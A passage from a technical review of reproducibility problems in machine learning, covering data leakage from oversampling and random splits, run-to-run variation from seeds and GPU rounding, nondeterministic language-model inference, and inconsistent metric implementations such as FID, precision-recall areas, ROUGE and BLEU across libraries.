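Vandewiele and colleagues then looked at research on predicting premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. A public dataset holds 300 recordings, only 38 of them from pregnancies that ended early. Of 24 machine-learning studies that used it, they suspected that 11 had oversampled the data before the split. They rebuilt all 11, filling in missing details as favourably as they could.

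Seven of the studies reported an AUC, ranging from 0.89 to 0.99. The rebuilt versions scored 0.92 to 0.99 when oversampling came before the split, but the 11 methods scored only 0.47 to 0.62 when it came after. This is indirect evidence about what the original researchers did, but it's hard to see what else could make such weak methods look nearly perfect.

The same mistake probably affects commercial prediction. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) examined a widely used dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, 27% of whom had left the company. He trained ten types of model with 15 seeds each. The table gives the average F1 for identifying customers who left.

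| How the analysis handled the rare class | Correct order | All steps before the split |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.579 | 0.839 |
| Class weighting | 0.570 | 0.572 |

Class weighting makes errors on the rare class count for more during training, without adding rows. It is an argument of the model, so it applies only to the rows that the user passes to `fit`, and the order of the earlier steps hardly matters. SMOTE addresses the same problem in a separate step that returns an enlarged dataset. Unlike class weighting, it makes this leak possible, because the user has to remember to run it on the training rows alone.

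Roy's main result is a 13.1 percentage point rise in F1, averaged over SMOTE and class weighting. For SMOTE alone, the rise is 26 points. Part of this rise occurs because oversampling before the split also balances the test set, so that half of its rows are departing customers. This change alone would raise F1 from 0.58 to about 0.68, even if the model's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. The remaining 16 points or so come from the leak and the easier, partly synthetic test rows.

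Roy also ran the analysis with only the scaling done before the split. The average F1 was 0.5745, compared with 0.5744 for the correct order. This independently supports Roth's result for scaling.

### Random splits of grouped and time-ordered data

Changing how an analysis splits the data usually changes the training set as well as the test set. If a model does worse after the researcher puts all of each patient's records in the same set, the drop might come from training on fewer patients rather than from an inflated old score. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* by training a model once and changing only the test set.

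They studied how to detect faults in ball bearings from their vibrations. One of their datasets, from Paderborn University, contains many recordings of just 17 bearings, and each bearing is either healthy or has one type of fault throughout. A neural network can therefore classify a recording correctly by recognising the bearing. The table shows the average AUC when the network receives the vibrations as a raw signal, a frequency spectrum, or the spectrum of the signal's envelope (its outline).

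| Test recordings | Raw signal | Frequencies | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings not used in training | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Training bearings under a new load or speed | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Training bearings, repeat measurement in the same conditions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the raw signal, the network performs close to chance on new bearings, yet a random split of the recordings would make it look nearly perfect. The inflated scores also hide that the envelope is clearly the best input for new bearings, because all three inputs look equally good in the last two rows.

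In another dataset, from the University of Ottawa, each bearing passes through three states of health, so a model can't tell the state just by recognising the bearing. Testing on the same bearings used in training raised the AUC for the raw signal only from 0.87 to 0.90, but testing on later parts of the same recordings still raised it to almost 1.

Vieira and colleagues show that a bad split can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. They simulated 48 bearings, with three features that indicate a fault and 48 that only identify the bearing. No method could exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings. When tested on bearings it had trained on, logistic regression exceeded this limit and beat a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree did better when the models had trained on four or more bearings. Logistic regression was among the models least prone to memorising in Roth's experiments,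 so its resistance evidently depends on what the features contain.

The mistake is still common in this field. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues checked, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating conditions, and one didn't specify the split. All but one reported results above 97%.

There is less evidence about time-ordered data. Roth found 14 datasets with real timestamps and compared random splits with splits that train on earlier rows and test on later ones, keeping the training sets the same size. Random splits raised the AUC by 0.023 on average, though it rose in only eight of the 14 datasets. In 92 datasets of currency prices, where past prices should be of little use for predicting later ones, he found no such rise. The largest increase was 0.12, on a sample of 20,000 transactions from a credit-card fraud dataset, but it fell to 0.013 on the full 284,000.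 Roth had only one dataset with grouped data, on advertisement clicks, and a random split raised its AUC by 0.01. Public datasets usually lack the columns that identify people, so his collection is poorly suited to studying leakage in grouped data.

Even a well-guarded test set can overstate a model's performance if it resembles the training data more than future users' data does. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a challenge to identify autism from brain scans, in which the organisers kept the test data private. The best entries reached an AUC of about 0.80, but only 0.72 on scans from a new site added after the challenge closed.

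### What a pipeline leaves unprotected

The ranking of errors matters for tool design, and Roth, the study's sole author, has a stake in it because he develops a competitor to scikit-learn that is designed to block such leaks. He ran the experiments in scikit-learn and reports that leaving out the few datasets from his own package changes nothing. But he has not yet released the raw results, so nobody else can check the odd baselines. All his datasets are tables with yes-or-no outcomes, and the ranking may differ for images or text.

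He also inserted the errors himself, which makes the comparisons fair, but researchers' own mistakes may be larger or smaller than the ones he inserted. Someone who tries 500 versions of a model over several months will inflate the score more than someone who picks the best of ten.

The results of Roy, Vandewiele, Rosenblatt and Vieira nevertheless all suggest that a pipeline prevents only some kinds of leakage. It fully prevents leakage from scaling, which is usually the least harmful kind on ordinary tabular data. It also prevents much larger errors when the user puts feature selection or label-based encoding inside it. But it can't prevent a researcher from comparing ten pipelines on the same test rows, or from splitting one patient's records at random between the training and test sets.

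Those gaps matter because the larger errors are not rare. In the GitHub notebooks that Yang and colleagues scanned, repeated use of the same test data was more common than leaked preprocessing. Yet preprocessing is the first topic in scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, and Roth argues that textbooks overemphasise it as well. Developers would probably prevent the most false conclusions by starting with the functions that split data and score models. In fields such as genetics and brain imaging, where columns far outnumber rows, keeping feature selection inside the pipeline is just as urgent.

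## Seeds and run-to-run variation

An analysis without leakage can still give a different score each time it runs. This happens mainly with neural networks, because their training uses random numbers at several points and usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Library defaults affect how much of this variation a researcher sees.

### What a seed controls

A network starts training with random weights. The program then shuffles the training examples, usually into a new order on every pass, and feeds them to the network in batches. With images, it often also flips or crops each one at random (augmentation). Many networks also use dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

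All these random choices come from pseudo-random generators, so setting seeds can make them repeatable. Seeding one generator may not be enough, because Python, NumPy and the deep-learning library each have their own.

Seeds don't control rounding errors, which depend on the order of additions and are larger in less precise number formats. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format which can represent only the even numbers between 256 and 512. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because rounding removes each 1, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The same problem occurs at 16,777,216 in the more precise 32-bit format, and smaller rounding differences occur in almost any long sum. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads, and in some operations each thread adds its part to the total whenever it finishes, so the order can vary between runs.

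To avoid this, the user has to request deterministic kernels, which are GPU routines that always add in the same order.

| Source of variation | How to remove it | Default in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, data order, augmentation, dropout | Seed every generator | No fixed seed |
| Order of additions on the GPU | Request deterministic kernels | Not requested |
| Timing several algorithms and keeping the fastest | Turn the timing off | Timing already off |

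### From 9% to 99% accuracy

Often-quoted figures on this variation come from *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained six networks to classify small images, 16 times each with no seeds fixed and 16 times with all seeds fixed. They repeated this with 11 combinations of library versions, always on the same machine. The table gives the largest accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst of 16 runs.

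| Network | Images | No seeds fixed | All seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | Handwritten digits | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | Handwritten digits | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | Handwritten digits | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | Photographs, 10 classes | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | Photographs, 10 classes | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | Photographs, 100 classes | 2.8 | 2.9 |

In their review, Gundersen and colleagues cite this experiment for 16 identical runs with accuracies from 9% to 99%. They then mention that most practitioners are unaware of variation caused by how an experiment is implemented, so a reader could easily blame the software for the whole range. The original experiment trained LeNet5 with no seeds fixed, and accuracies ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. Four of the 16 runs hardly learned anything, which Pham and colleagues attribute to the random starting weights. The range is a good reason not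 to trust a single run, but it doesn't measure the effect of the software.

With every seed fixed, WRN-28-10 scored between 77.3% and 80.2%, a gap of 2.9 points due to the tools alone. This is also an extreme, because it is the gap between the best and worst runs in whichever of the 11 library combinations varied most. In the combination that varied least, the gap was 1.6 points.

Run-to-run variation can reverse a comparison between two networks even when seeds are fixed. In fixed-seed runs, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%, but the best ResNet38 run beat the worst ResNet56 run by a full percentage point. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a researcher who trained each network once would pick the worse one about 11% of the time.

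### No seed or seed 42

By default, scikit-learn sets no seed, so users can't repeat a run exactly. Trainer, the class that runs the training loop in Hugging Face's Transformers library, uses a seed of 42 unless the user chooses another.

Training LeNet5 fails from about a quarter of its starting points. With no default seed, a researcher who trains the network twice without setting one has a 44% chance of seeing at least one failure. With a fixed default seed, every run starts from the same weights, so the researcher sees the network either always work or always fail. Two research groups could also get the same result only because both left the seed at 42.

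Chen and Wen (2022) add that a preset seed can leave training stuck at a poor solution and that there are no established techniques for choosing a better seed.

Trainer's default seed often fails to make runs exactly repeatable too. Adapting a language model to a classification task adds a new output layer with random weights. The user's script normally creates that layer before passing the model to Trainer, which only then sets the seed, so the layer's starting weights differ between runs. Hugging Face's documentation advises users to pass Trainer a function that builds the model, and the company's example scripts set the seed before creating the model. The `full_determinism` option, which requests deterministic kernels, is off by default.

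A library could avoid the choice by drawing a new seed for every run and saving it with the results. Repeated runs would then show the variation, and the user could still rerun any of them with its saved seed.

Exact repetition can also make a mistaken result look reliable. In *Impact of GPU Uncertainty on the Training of Predictive Deep Neural Networks*, Pietrowski, Gajda and colleagues (2021) fixed the starting weights of a network that predicts video frames and turned cuDNN off. Twelve runs on one GPU then gave identical results. With the same settings, the average error was 0.077 on CPUs and 0.011 on GPUs, so they concluded that GPUs help the network learn. The large difference disappeared when they later rewrote the network in PyTorch, and they retracted the paper, suspecting a bug in their original Chainer version.

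### One changed bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured each source of variation separately. For each source, they trained a 14-layer network on photographs 100 times, holding the other sources constant.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Data order | 0.25 |
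| Augmentation | 0.23 |
| cuDNN's kernels | 0.22 |
| All of these | 0.26 |

Any one of the four sources produces nearly all the variation by itself. If their effects were independent and added up, the last figure would be about 0.47.

Summers and Dinneen explain this with a smaller change. They trained the network twice with every source of variation fixed, except that they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 points. After three passes, they differed by 10.42 points (41.27% and 30.85%). Both networks finished near 90%, but with very different weights. When they repeated the experiment many times, changing a different weight each time, final accuracy varied about as much as it did with new random starting weights.

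A researcher who fixes the seeds but doesn't change the GPU kernels should therefore expect nearly as much variation as before. This matches Pham's results for the three larger networks but not for the LeNets, where fixing the seeds removed almost all the variation. The LeNets are tiny and the task is easy, so rounding differences may have grown less.

The same finding undermines the stronger claim by Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, that GPU randomness dominates the other sources of variation. They trained a 50-layer network 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds, and the standard deviation of accuracy with one seed was 74% of that with different seeds. But this ratio isn't the GPU's share of the total variation. In Summers and Dinneen's table, data order alone gives 96% of the full standard deviation and cuDNN alone gives 85%, and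 they can't both be the dominant source.

### Similar accuracy, different predictions

Any two of Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on about 10.7% of the 10,000 test images, or 1,070 images. If a coin toss decided which network was right about each of these, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of √1,070, or about 33 images. Dividing by √2 gives the standard deviation of a single network's accuracy, 0.23 percentage points, which is almost exactly what they measured. The runs therefore seem to produce networks that are about equally good overall but make different mistakes.

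*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. With all seeds fixed, a 50-layer network's accuracy averaged 76.6% with a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, yet two runs disagreed on 14.7% of the test images. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports that language models fine-tuned with different seeds also varied significantly, both in their scores and in individual predictions.

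A model's average performance can be stable across training runs while its results for some groups vary, which matters if the model makes decisions about individual people. Zhuang and colleagues trained a network on celebrity photographs and found that the share of positive cases it missed varied 4.6 times as much between runs for men as for the whole dataset. Men with a positive label made up 0.8% of the training images. Part of the extra variation probably arises because a rate based on few test cases shifts more when one prediction changes.

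Small counts also explain some of the most dramatic figures in Pham's study. Accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5% between runs with the same seeds. The test data had 21 camels, so the number correct ranged from 8 to 19, and camels varied the most of the 100 classes.

### The cost of deterministic training

Deterministic kernels can't always use the fastest method. Summers and Dinneen report that determinism in cuDNN reduces speed by about 15%. Zhuang and colleagues measured GPU time for ten common image networks and found that the slowdown depended heavily on the network. On a V100, a GPU from 2017, deterministic training took 1.01 times as long as normal for MobileNet and 1.85 times as long for VGG-19. The largest slowdown among the ten networks was 2.11 times, on the older P100.

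Their abstract gives a much larger "overhead up to 746%". This figure comes from a test network with unusually large 7×7 filters on the P100, and it means that training took 7.46 times as long, not 746% longer. The same network took 2.41 times as long on the V100 and 1.96 times on the T4.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested Google's TPU, a chip designed to compute in a fixed order. With all seeds fixed, accuracy didn't vary between runs. But changing only the order of the images changed the trained network, even when all 50,000 were in a single batch, where order should make no mathematical difference.

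They conclude that nondeterminism "must be controlled at all levels" or is not worth controlling at all. That is right for anyone who needs to repeat a run exactly, for example to find a bug or investigate why a model made a particular decision. Deterministic training doesn't help much in showing that one method beats another, because it produces only one of many possible outcomes. The extra GPU time it takes would be better used for more runs with different seeds.

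These measurements are dated, since they come from TensorFlow versions 1.10 to 2.4 and from PyTorch and GPUs of the same period. Pham's team had to set an environment flag and work around individual operations to make TensorFlow deterministic. TensorFlow now has a single setting for this, which is off by default, as is PyTorch's. Zhuang and colleagues left out training across many machines, which is how developers train large models today.

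### How papers handle seeds

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, read 85 articles on language processing from 2015 to 2021 and classed 48 as using seeds in a risky way. Half of these used a single fixed seed, often for "replicability". The other half compared models by training each with several seeds and changing nothing else.

The second group probably doesn't belong with the first. Bethard objects that each model might perform best with different settings, and that a fair comparison would vary or tune all of them. But varying the seed does reveal some of the variation, and Pham and colleagues recommend it. Counting only the articles that used a single seed gives 28%. The true share could be higher, because his search required the words "random seed", and authors who never mention seeds probably ran their model once.

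Bethard also recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. This is safe if the researcher chooses by validation score and keeps the trained network, not just the seed. If changing one bit in one weight can change the outcome, a seed that gives a good result on one GPU may give an average one on another.

Other counts suggest that repeated training is uncommon.

- Pham and colleagues checked 225 papers that trained deep networks, mostly from 2019 conferences, and 19.5% of them repeated identical runs.
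- *Evaluating the method reproducibility of deep learning models in the biodiversity domain* (2024) found that 21 of 61 papers averaged several trainings. Only three fixed every kind of seed.
- In the sample of defect-prediction papers that Destefanis and colleagues audited, the most common number of repetitions was one, in 26 studies. Six studies used 100.

The first two counts cover different fields, so the higher share in the later one doesn't show that practice has improved.

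Pham and colleagues also found 23 papers that used the same networks as their experiment, reported an improvement of less than 2.9 points and didn't repeat their runs. They think the conclusions of all 23 are likely to be affected. That judgment is probably too harsh, because 2.9 points is an extreme gap on a test set of 2,500 images. If the variation comes mainly from disagreements between runs that happen not to cancel out, it would be about half as large on the usual 10,000 images.

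One obvious reason to run an experiment only once is the time it takes. A single WRN-28-10 run took Pham's team around five hours, and no default can make 16 of them quick. Another reason is not knowing that runs with the same seed can give different results. Pham and colleagues emailed 19,333 people who had contributed to deep-learning projects on GitHub and got 901 valid answers. When asked whether training with fixed seeds is deterministic, 63% said they expected it to be and 20% were unsure. Some of the 63% may have been right about their own work, for example if they train on a single CPU thread.

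The answers had almost no correlation with years of experience (r = 0.03). Experienced people should know more if poor training were the whole explanation. The result fits better with a setting that nobody learns about because the software never shows it.

Conferences now ask authors about seeds. On the checklist in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026), authors say whether their paper describes how they set seeds and whether it states the number of runs behind each result. They can truthfully answer yes to both even if they ran each experiment only once.

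Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, changed a setting in research code and checked whether the project's own tests or example runs then failed. The changes included adding one to a seed, loosening a library version requirement and turning off balanced splitting. The checks caught 2 of 23 changes, neither of them to a seed. Missing a seed change isn't necessarily a fault, because if adding one to a seed makes a test fail, the test may be too strict or the result too fragile. A more useful check would run the experiment with several seeds and fail if the conclusion changed.

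### The same experiment on different platforms

Cloud platforms choose the hardware, the library versions and many settings for the user. *Out-of-the-Box Reproducibility*, a 2019 survey by Isdahl and Gundersen, scored platforms on how well they supported reproducible results. BEAT and Floydhub scored highest, with Codalab and Kaggle close behind. The most widely used platforms, from the big technology companies, scored poorly. The ranking is out of date, and Floydhub has since closed.

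In a follow-up experiment, Gundersen, Shamsaliei and Isdahl ran the same analysis on four platforms (*Do machine learning platforms provide out-of-the-box reproducibility?*, 2021). According to *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (2025), the results differed by a statistically significant amount, and none of the platforms they evaluated had every feature needed for reproducibility. It also describes features for repeatable runs as optional extras rather than defaults.

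A significant difference means the platforms probably differed by more than chance. It doesn't show how large the difference was, or whether the hardware, the library versions or the preset options caused it. Finding the cause would require changing one of these at a time, as Zhuang and colleagues did with GPUs.

*The NCI Imaging Data Commons as a platform for reproducible research* (2023) describes repeated runs of a tissue-image analysis on cloud services. The model's AUC differed by up to 0.045 between runs when the researchers retrained it, but by at most 0.001 when they only applied a trained model to new images. Each training run took almost two days and cost about $32.

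### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Small differences matter more when a model generates text. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token a score, and the software draws one at random, favouring high scores. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours them. At temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest score, so there is no random draw for a seed to control.

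Even so, the same question can get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the main cause is variation in batch size. People often blame GPU threads that finish in a different order, as in training. The kernels that usually run a finished language model give identical results for identical batches. But a server processes many users' requests together, and the kernels divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

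The rounding differences affect the output only when two tokens have almost the same score. One request then gets the first token and another gets the second, and the rest of each response builds on that choice. Horace He and colleagues asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

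With kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these kernels raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang later introduced similar modes, which users have to turn on.

Higher precision also helps, because much smaller rounding errors rarely change the outcome of a near-tie. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16 without random sampling. Its accuracy varied by up to 9% depending on the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. Computing in 32-bit numbers removed most of this variation but takes more memory and time.

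Users of a hosted model can't choose its kernels or precision. *ERRAND* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, deals with this by basing its claims only on comparisons across several seeds. Each seed fixes the simulated world in which the agent works, but the model's answers still vary, so a rerun recreates the test without reproducing the score.

### How many runs are enough?

For a comparison of two models, a standard approximation is

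runs of each model ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

With Summers and Dinneen's standard deviation of roughly 0.25 points, about four runs of each model give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed is slightly higher because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 100 runs of each model.

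Small benchmarks are much noisier. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested reasoning models on mathematics problems. One test, the 2024 AIME competition, has 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. They found standard deviations between seeds of 5 points or more. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes about 16 runs of each model to detect a 5-point difference, and many papers had claimed improvements of about that size from far fewer runs. Current models answer nearly all of the AIME questions correctly, which leaves less room for variation, but any new benchmark with a few dozen hard tasks will have the same problem.

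More runs can't make up for having few questions. They average out the random variation between runs, but a model that happens to suit the 30 questions on the test will keep its advantage however many seeds the researcher tries.

A small number of runs also can't show that two methods perform equally well, because real differences are easy to miss. To support that claim, researchers can use an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large a difference can be before it matters in practice, then check whether the uncertainty interval lies entirely within that margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies this approach to machine learning. To study realistic variation, it uses a public collection of 1,000 trained copies of one small network, each trained from a different seed. It also recomputes the predictions of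 every copy, and the resulting accuracy matches the published value exactly for 999 of them and differs by one image for the other.

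## The same metric or model in different libraries

Researchers can measure a library's effect by using two libraries to score the same saved predictions against the same data. If one gives a score of 43 and the other 45, the random seeds, the training data and the model author's skill cannot explain the difference.

Comparing the same metric or model across libraries comes closer to isolating the tool's effect than surveying papers or scanning notebooks does, because the tool can cause an error even when the user makes no mistake. If a scoring function is wrong, everyone who calls it gets a wrong score. It is still unclear how many people call such functions and whether correct scores would change their conclusions.

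Libraries can disagree for three reasons. One library may have a bug, so that it doesn't compute what the method specifies, and its maintainers can fix this. Two libraries may correctly compute different quantities under the same name, in which case they need clearer names. Or a library may have an undocumented default that changes the score, which users can't easily discover. Often the library does document the setting but the published paper omits it, which is no better for the paper's readers.

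### Shrinking images before scoring them

Researchers usually judge an image generator by how closely a large set of its images resembles a set of real ones. The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels and passes it through Inception, a network for classifying photographs, which turns the image into a list of numbers. For each set, the program computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these numbers, and then

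FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better, and two identical sets score 0.

The resizing step can distort the result. Suppose a program halves a row of pixels that alternate between black and white. If it keeps every second pixel, the row becomes solid black. If it averages neighbouring pixels, the row becomes grey, which is how the original looks from a distance. The black row shows aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern. The more a program shrinks an image, the wider the area it has to average over to prevent aliasing.

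Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the Python image library PIL widens this area automatically, while PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default, though TensorFlow 2 has an option to do so. The researchers tested the effect on photographs of faces and on images from StyleGAN2, a strong generator at the time. Bilinear and bicubic in the table are two formulas for weighting neighbouring pixels.

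| Resizing function | Real photographs compared with themselves, resized by PIL bicubic | Generated images compared with real ones, resized by PIL bicubic | Generated and real images both resized by this function |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel only | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

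Both sets contain the same photographs, so the first column of scores would be all zeros if the functions were equivalent. But changing the library can move the score by more than 4 points, while recent generators typically differed by less than 1 point on these photographs.

The last column shows that most of the error cancels out when the same function resizes both sets. The large errors come from mixing libraries, which can easily happen if one group publishes statistics for the real images and another compares its generated images with them. The error cancels less completely on MetFaces, another collection of faces, where using PyTorch's function for both sets gave 57.46 and using PIL's bicubic function for both gave 65.32.

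TensorFlow and PyTorch also give almost identical results here. Comparing them would not have revealed a problem, because both used the same shortcut.

File formats can matter even more. PIL saves JPEG files at quality 75 by default. When Parmar and colleagues compressed the face photographs at that setting, at a size of 256 pixels, the FID between the compressed and uncompressed versions was about 21, although the two sets look the same to the eye. Parmar and colleagues also trained a generator on photographs of churches that were already stored as JPEGs, and saving its output as JPEGs of quality 87 improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48.

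Aliased resizing is a defect by the standards of signal processing. Fixing it is awkward because scores computed with the corrected method are not comparable with older ones. Parmar and colleagues released their corrected version under a separate name, clean-fid, which at least lets researchers state which version they used.

### Two areas under one curve

Researchers often summarise the performance of a rare-event detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) against recall (the share of real cases flagged). Each threshold for flagging gives one point on the curve, and the software computes the area from these points.

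Suppose 10 of 100 cases are positive and a useless detector gives all 100 the same score. Any threshold that flags one case flags them all, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Average precision summarizes the precision-recall curve by multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and summing the results, which gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The trapezoidal rule joins the points with straight lines, starting by convention from a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and gives an area of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55.

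Only the lower figure reflects performance the detector can achieve. Flagging a random half of the cases would give a recall of 0.5 and a precision of still about 0.1, but the straight line has a precision of 0.55 at that point. *Inherent Limits on Topology-Based Link Prediction* (2023) explains that, in general, combining two detectors does not produce precision and recall values on a straight line between theirs. In scikit-learn, `average_precision_score` uses the first method, while passing the curve's points to the general-purpose function `auc` uses the second.

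Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, show how much this can matter with real data. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, whether scenes in a collection of videos were abnormal. About 23% of the 2.3 million frames were abnormal. The model answered only yes or no, so every frame had one of two scores.

| How they scored each frame | Average precision | Trapezoidal rule |
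|---|---|---|
| The model's yes or no | 50.66% | 74.06% |
| The model's probability of "yes" | 70.25% | 70.63% |

The probability scores better by the first method and worse by the second, although the model and its answers are identical. No threshold that flagged any frames had a precision above 52.23%, so an area of 74.06% is impossible to justify. Judging from these figures, the "yes" frames included about 95% of the abnormal ones, so the first straight line spans almost the entire curve, as in the example with 100 cases.

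Ties can also distort the ordinary AUC. The evaluation code for UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos, processes tied frames one at a time, so the result depends on the order in which they appear. Song and Lee found that the gap between the most and least favourable orders averaged 31 percentage points when they scored frames by the model's answers and 0.2 points when they used its probabilities. The AUC for a real file would fall somewhere between the values for those two orders, but researchers who reuse the benchmark's code inherit the problem without choosing it.

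The two areas differ mainly in definition, and each has its own name. If an author reports only "area under the precision-recall curve", readers can't tell which one was calculated. Song and Lee cite a 2024 *Genome Biology* paper by Chen and colleagues whose title describes the values from commonly used tools as conflicting and overly optimistic.

### Counting matching words

ROUGE scores a computer-written summary by its overlap with a human one. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE. Only 5% listed the settings and 35% cited a software package. Of the package citations, 76% were to software with scoring errors.

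Grusky tested 17 packages on the same summaries of about 13,000 news articles and compared their scores with those of the original program, ROUGE-1.5.5. Only one package always matched the original, and its download also contains a faulty package with the same name.

The 76% is a share of citations, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of the papers reached wrong conclusions. Grusky measured how many summaries each package scored differently, but not how large the differences were, so a package with small errors in a seventh of summaries counts the same as one with large errors in nearly all of them. Grusky's estimate that more than 2,000 papers used faulty software assumes that papers that cited no package used faulty ones as often as papers that cited one.

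Some errors clearly favour particular kinds of output. ROUGE combines precision and recall into one score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The original program weights precision and recall equally (β = 1), but a package from Microsoft uses β = 1.2, which gives recall more weight. A long summary with a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.375 in the original program, as does a short one with those values reversed. In Microsoft's package, the long one scores 0.393 and the short one 0.359.

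Grusky concluded from the package's history that its developers had confused two options of ROUGE-1.5.5. But a comment in the code attributes the value to a discussion with Hovey, a co-author of the paper that the code follows, so the choice may have been deliberate. Almost everyone who works on image captions uses this package, so their scores are consistent with each other but in effect follow a different definition of ROUGE.

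Another package, files2rouge, changed its default for stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that "walked" matches "walking". The package had no stemming before October 2019, then offered it as an option, and has turned it on by default since August 2020. The same command can therefore give different scores depending on when the user installed the package. Stemming raised ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points for a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences, while the average gap between the five best models on that benchmark was 0.50 points.

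Machine translation had a similar problem with BLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) found that 98.8% of 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 used it. BLEU averages the precision of sequences of one to four words and penalises translations that are too short. The score therefore depends on what counts as a word, such as whether "rich-text" is one word or two.

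Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations three times, each time using a different common method to split them and the human reference translations into words. The German-to-English BLEU scores were 31.2, 31.7 and 33.0. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged about 1 point across 12 language directions, which is larger than the improvements many papers reported. Post also tried to work out which method seven influential papers had used, but he could not be sure for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

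Post's response was SacreBLEU, a program that scores plain translated text. It downloads the reference translations itself, so users cannot alter them, and divides all the text into words by one standard method. This removes the choice that caused most of the variation. With the score, it prints a signature, a single line of abbreviated settings that authors can paste into a paper. The signature records the method of dividing words (such as `tok.13a`), the treatment of capital letters, the languages, the number of references, the smoothing method, the test set and the software version. Two SacreBLEU scores with the same signature are comparable.

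Marie and colleagues found that SacreBLEU was still far from standard in 2020, two years after its release. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes it as the gold standard for published scores, but does not report how many authors use it.

Recording the version remains important with newer metrics. COMET scores translations with a neural network instead of counting words. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports scores for the same translations from two releases of the COMET software. With the newer release, the English-to-German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837, and the English-to-Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. Changing the Python version while keeping the newer release did not change the scores, so the likely cause is the COMET package.

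### Six copies of one recommender

Comparing models across libraries is harder than comparing metrics, because the model has to be trained separately in each library and results vary from run to run even within one library. Researchers can attribute a difference between libraries to the software with any confidence only if it is much larger than that variation.

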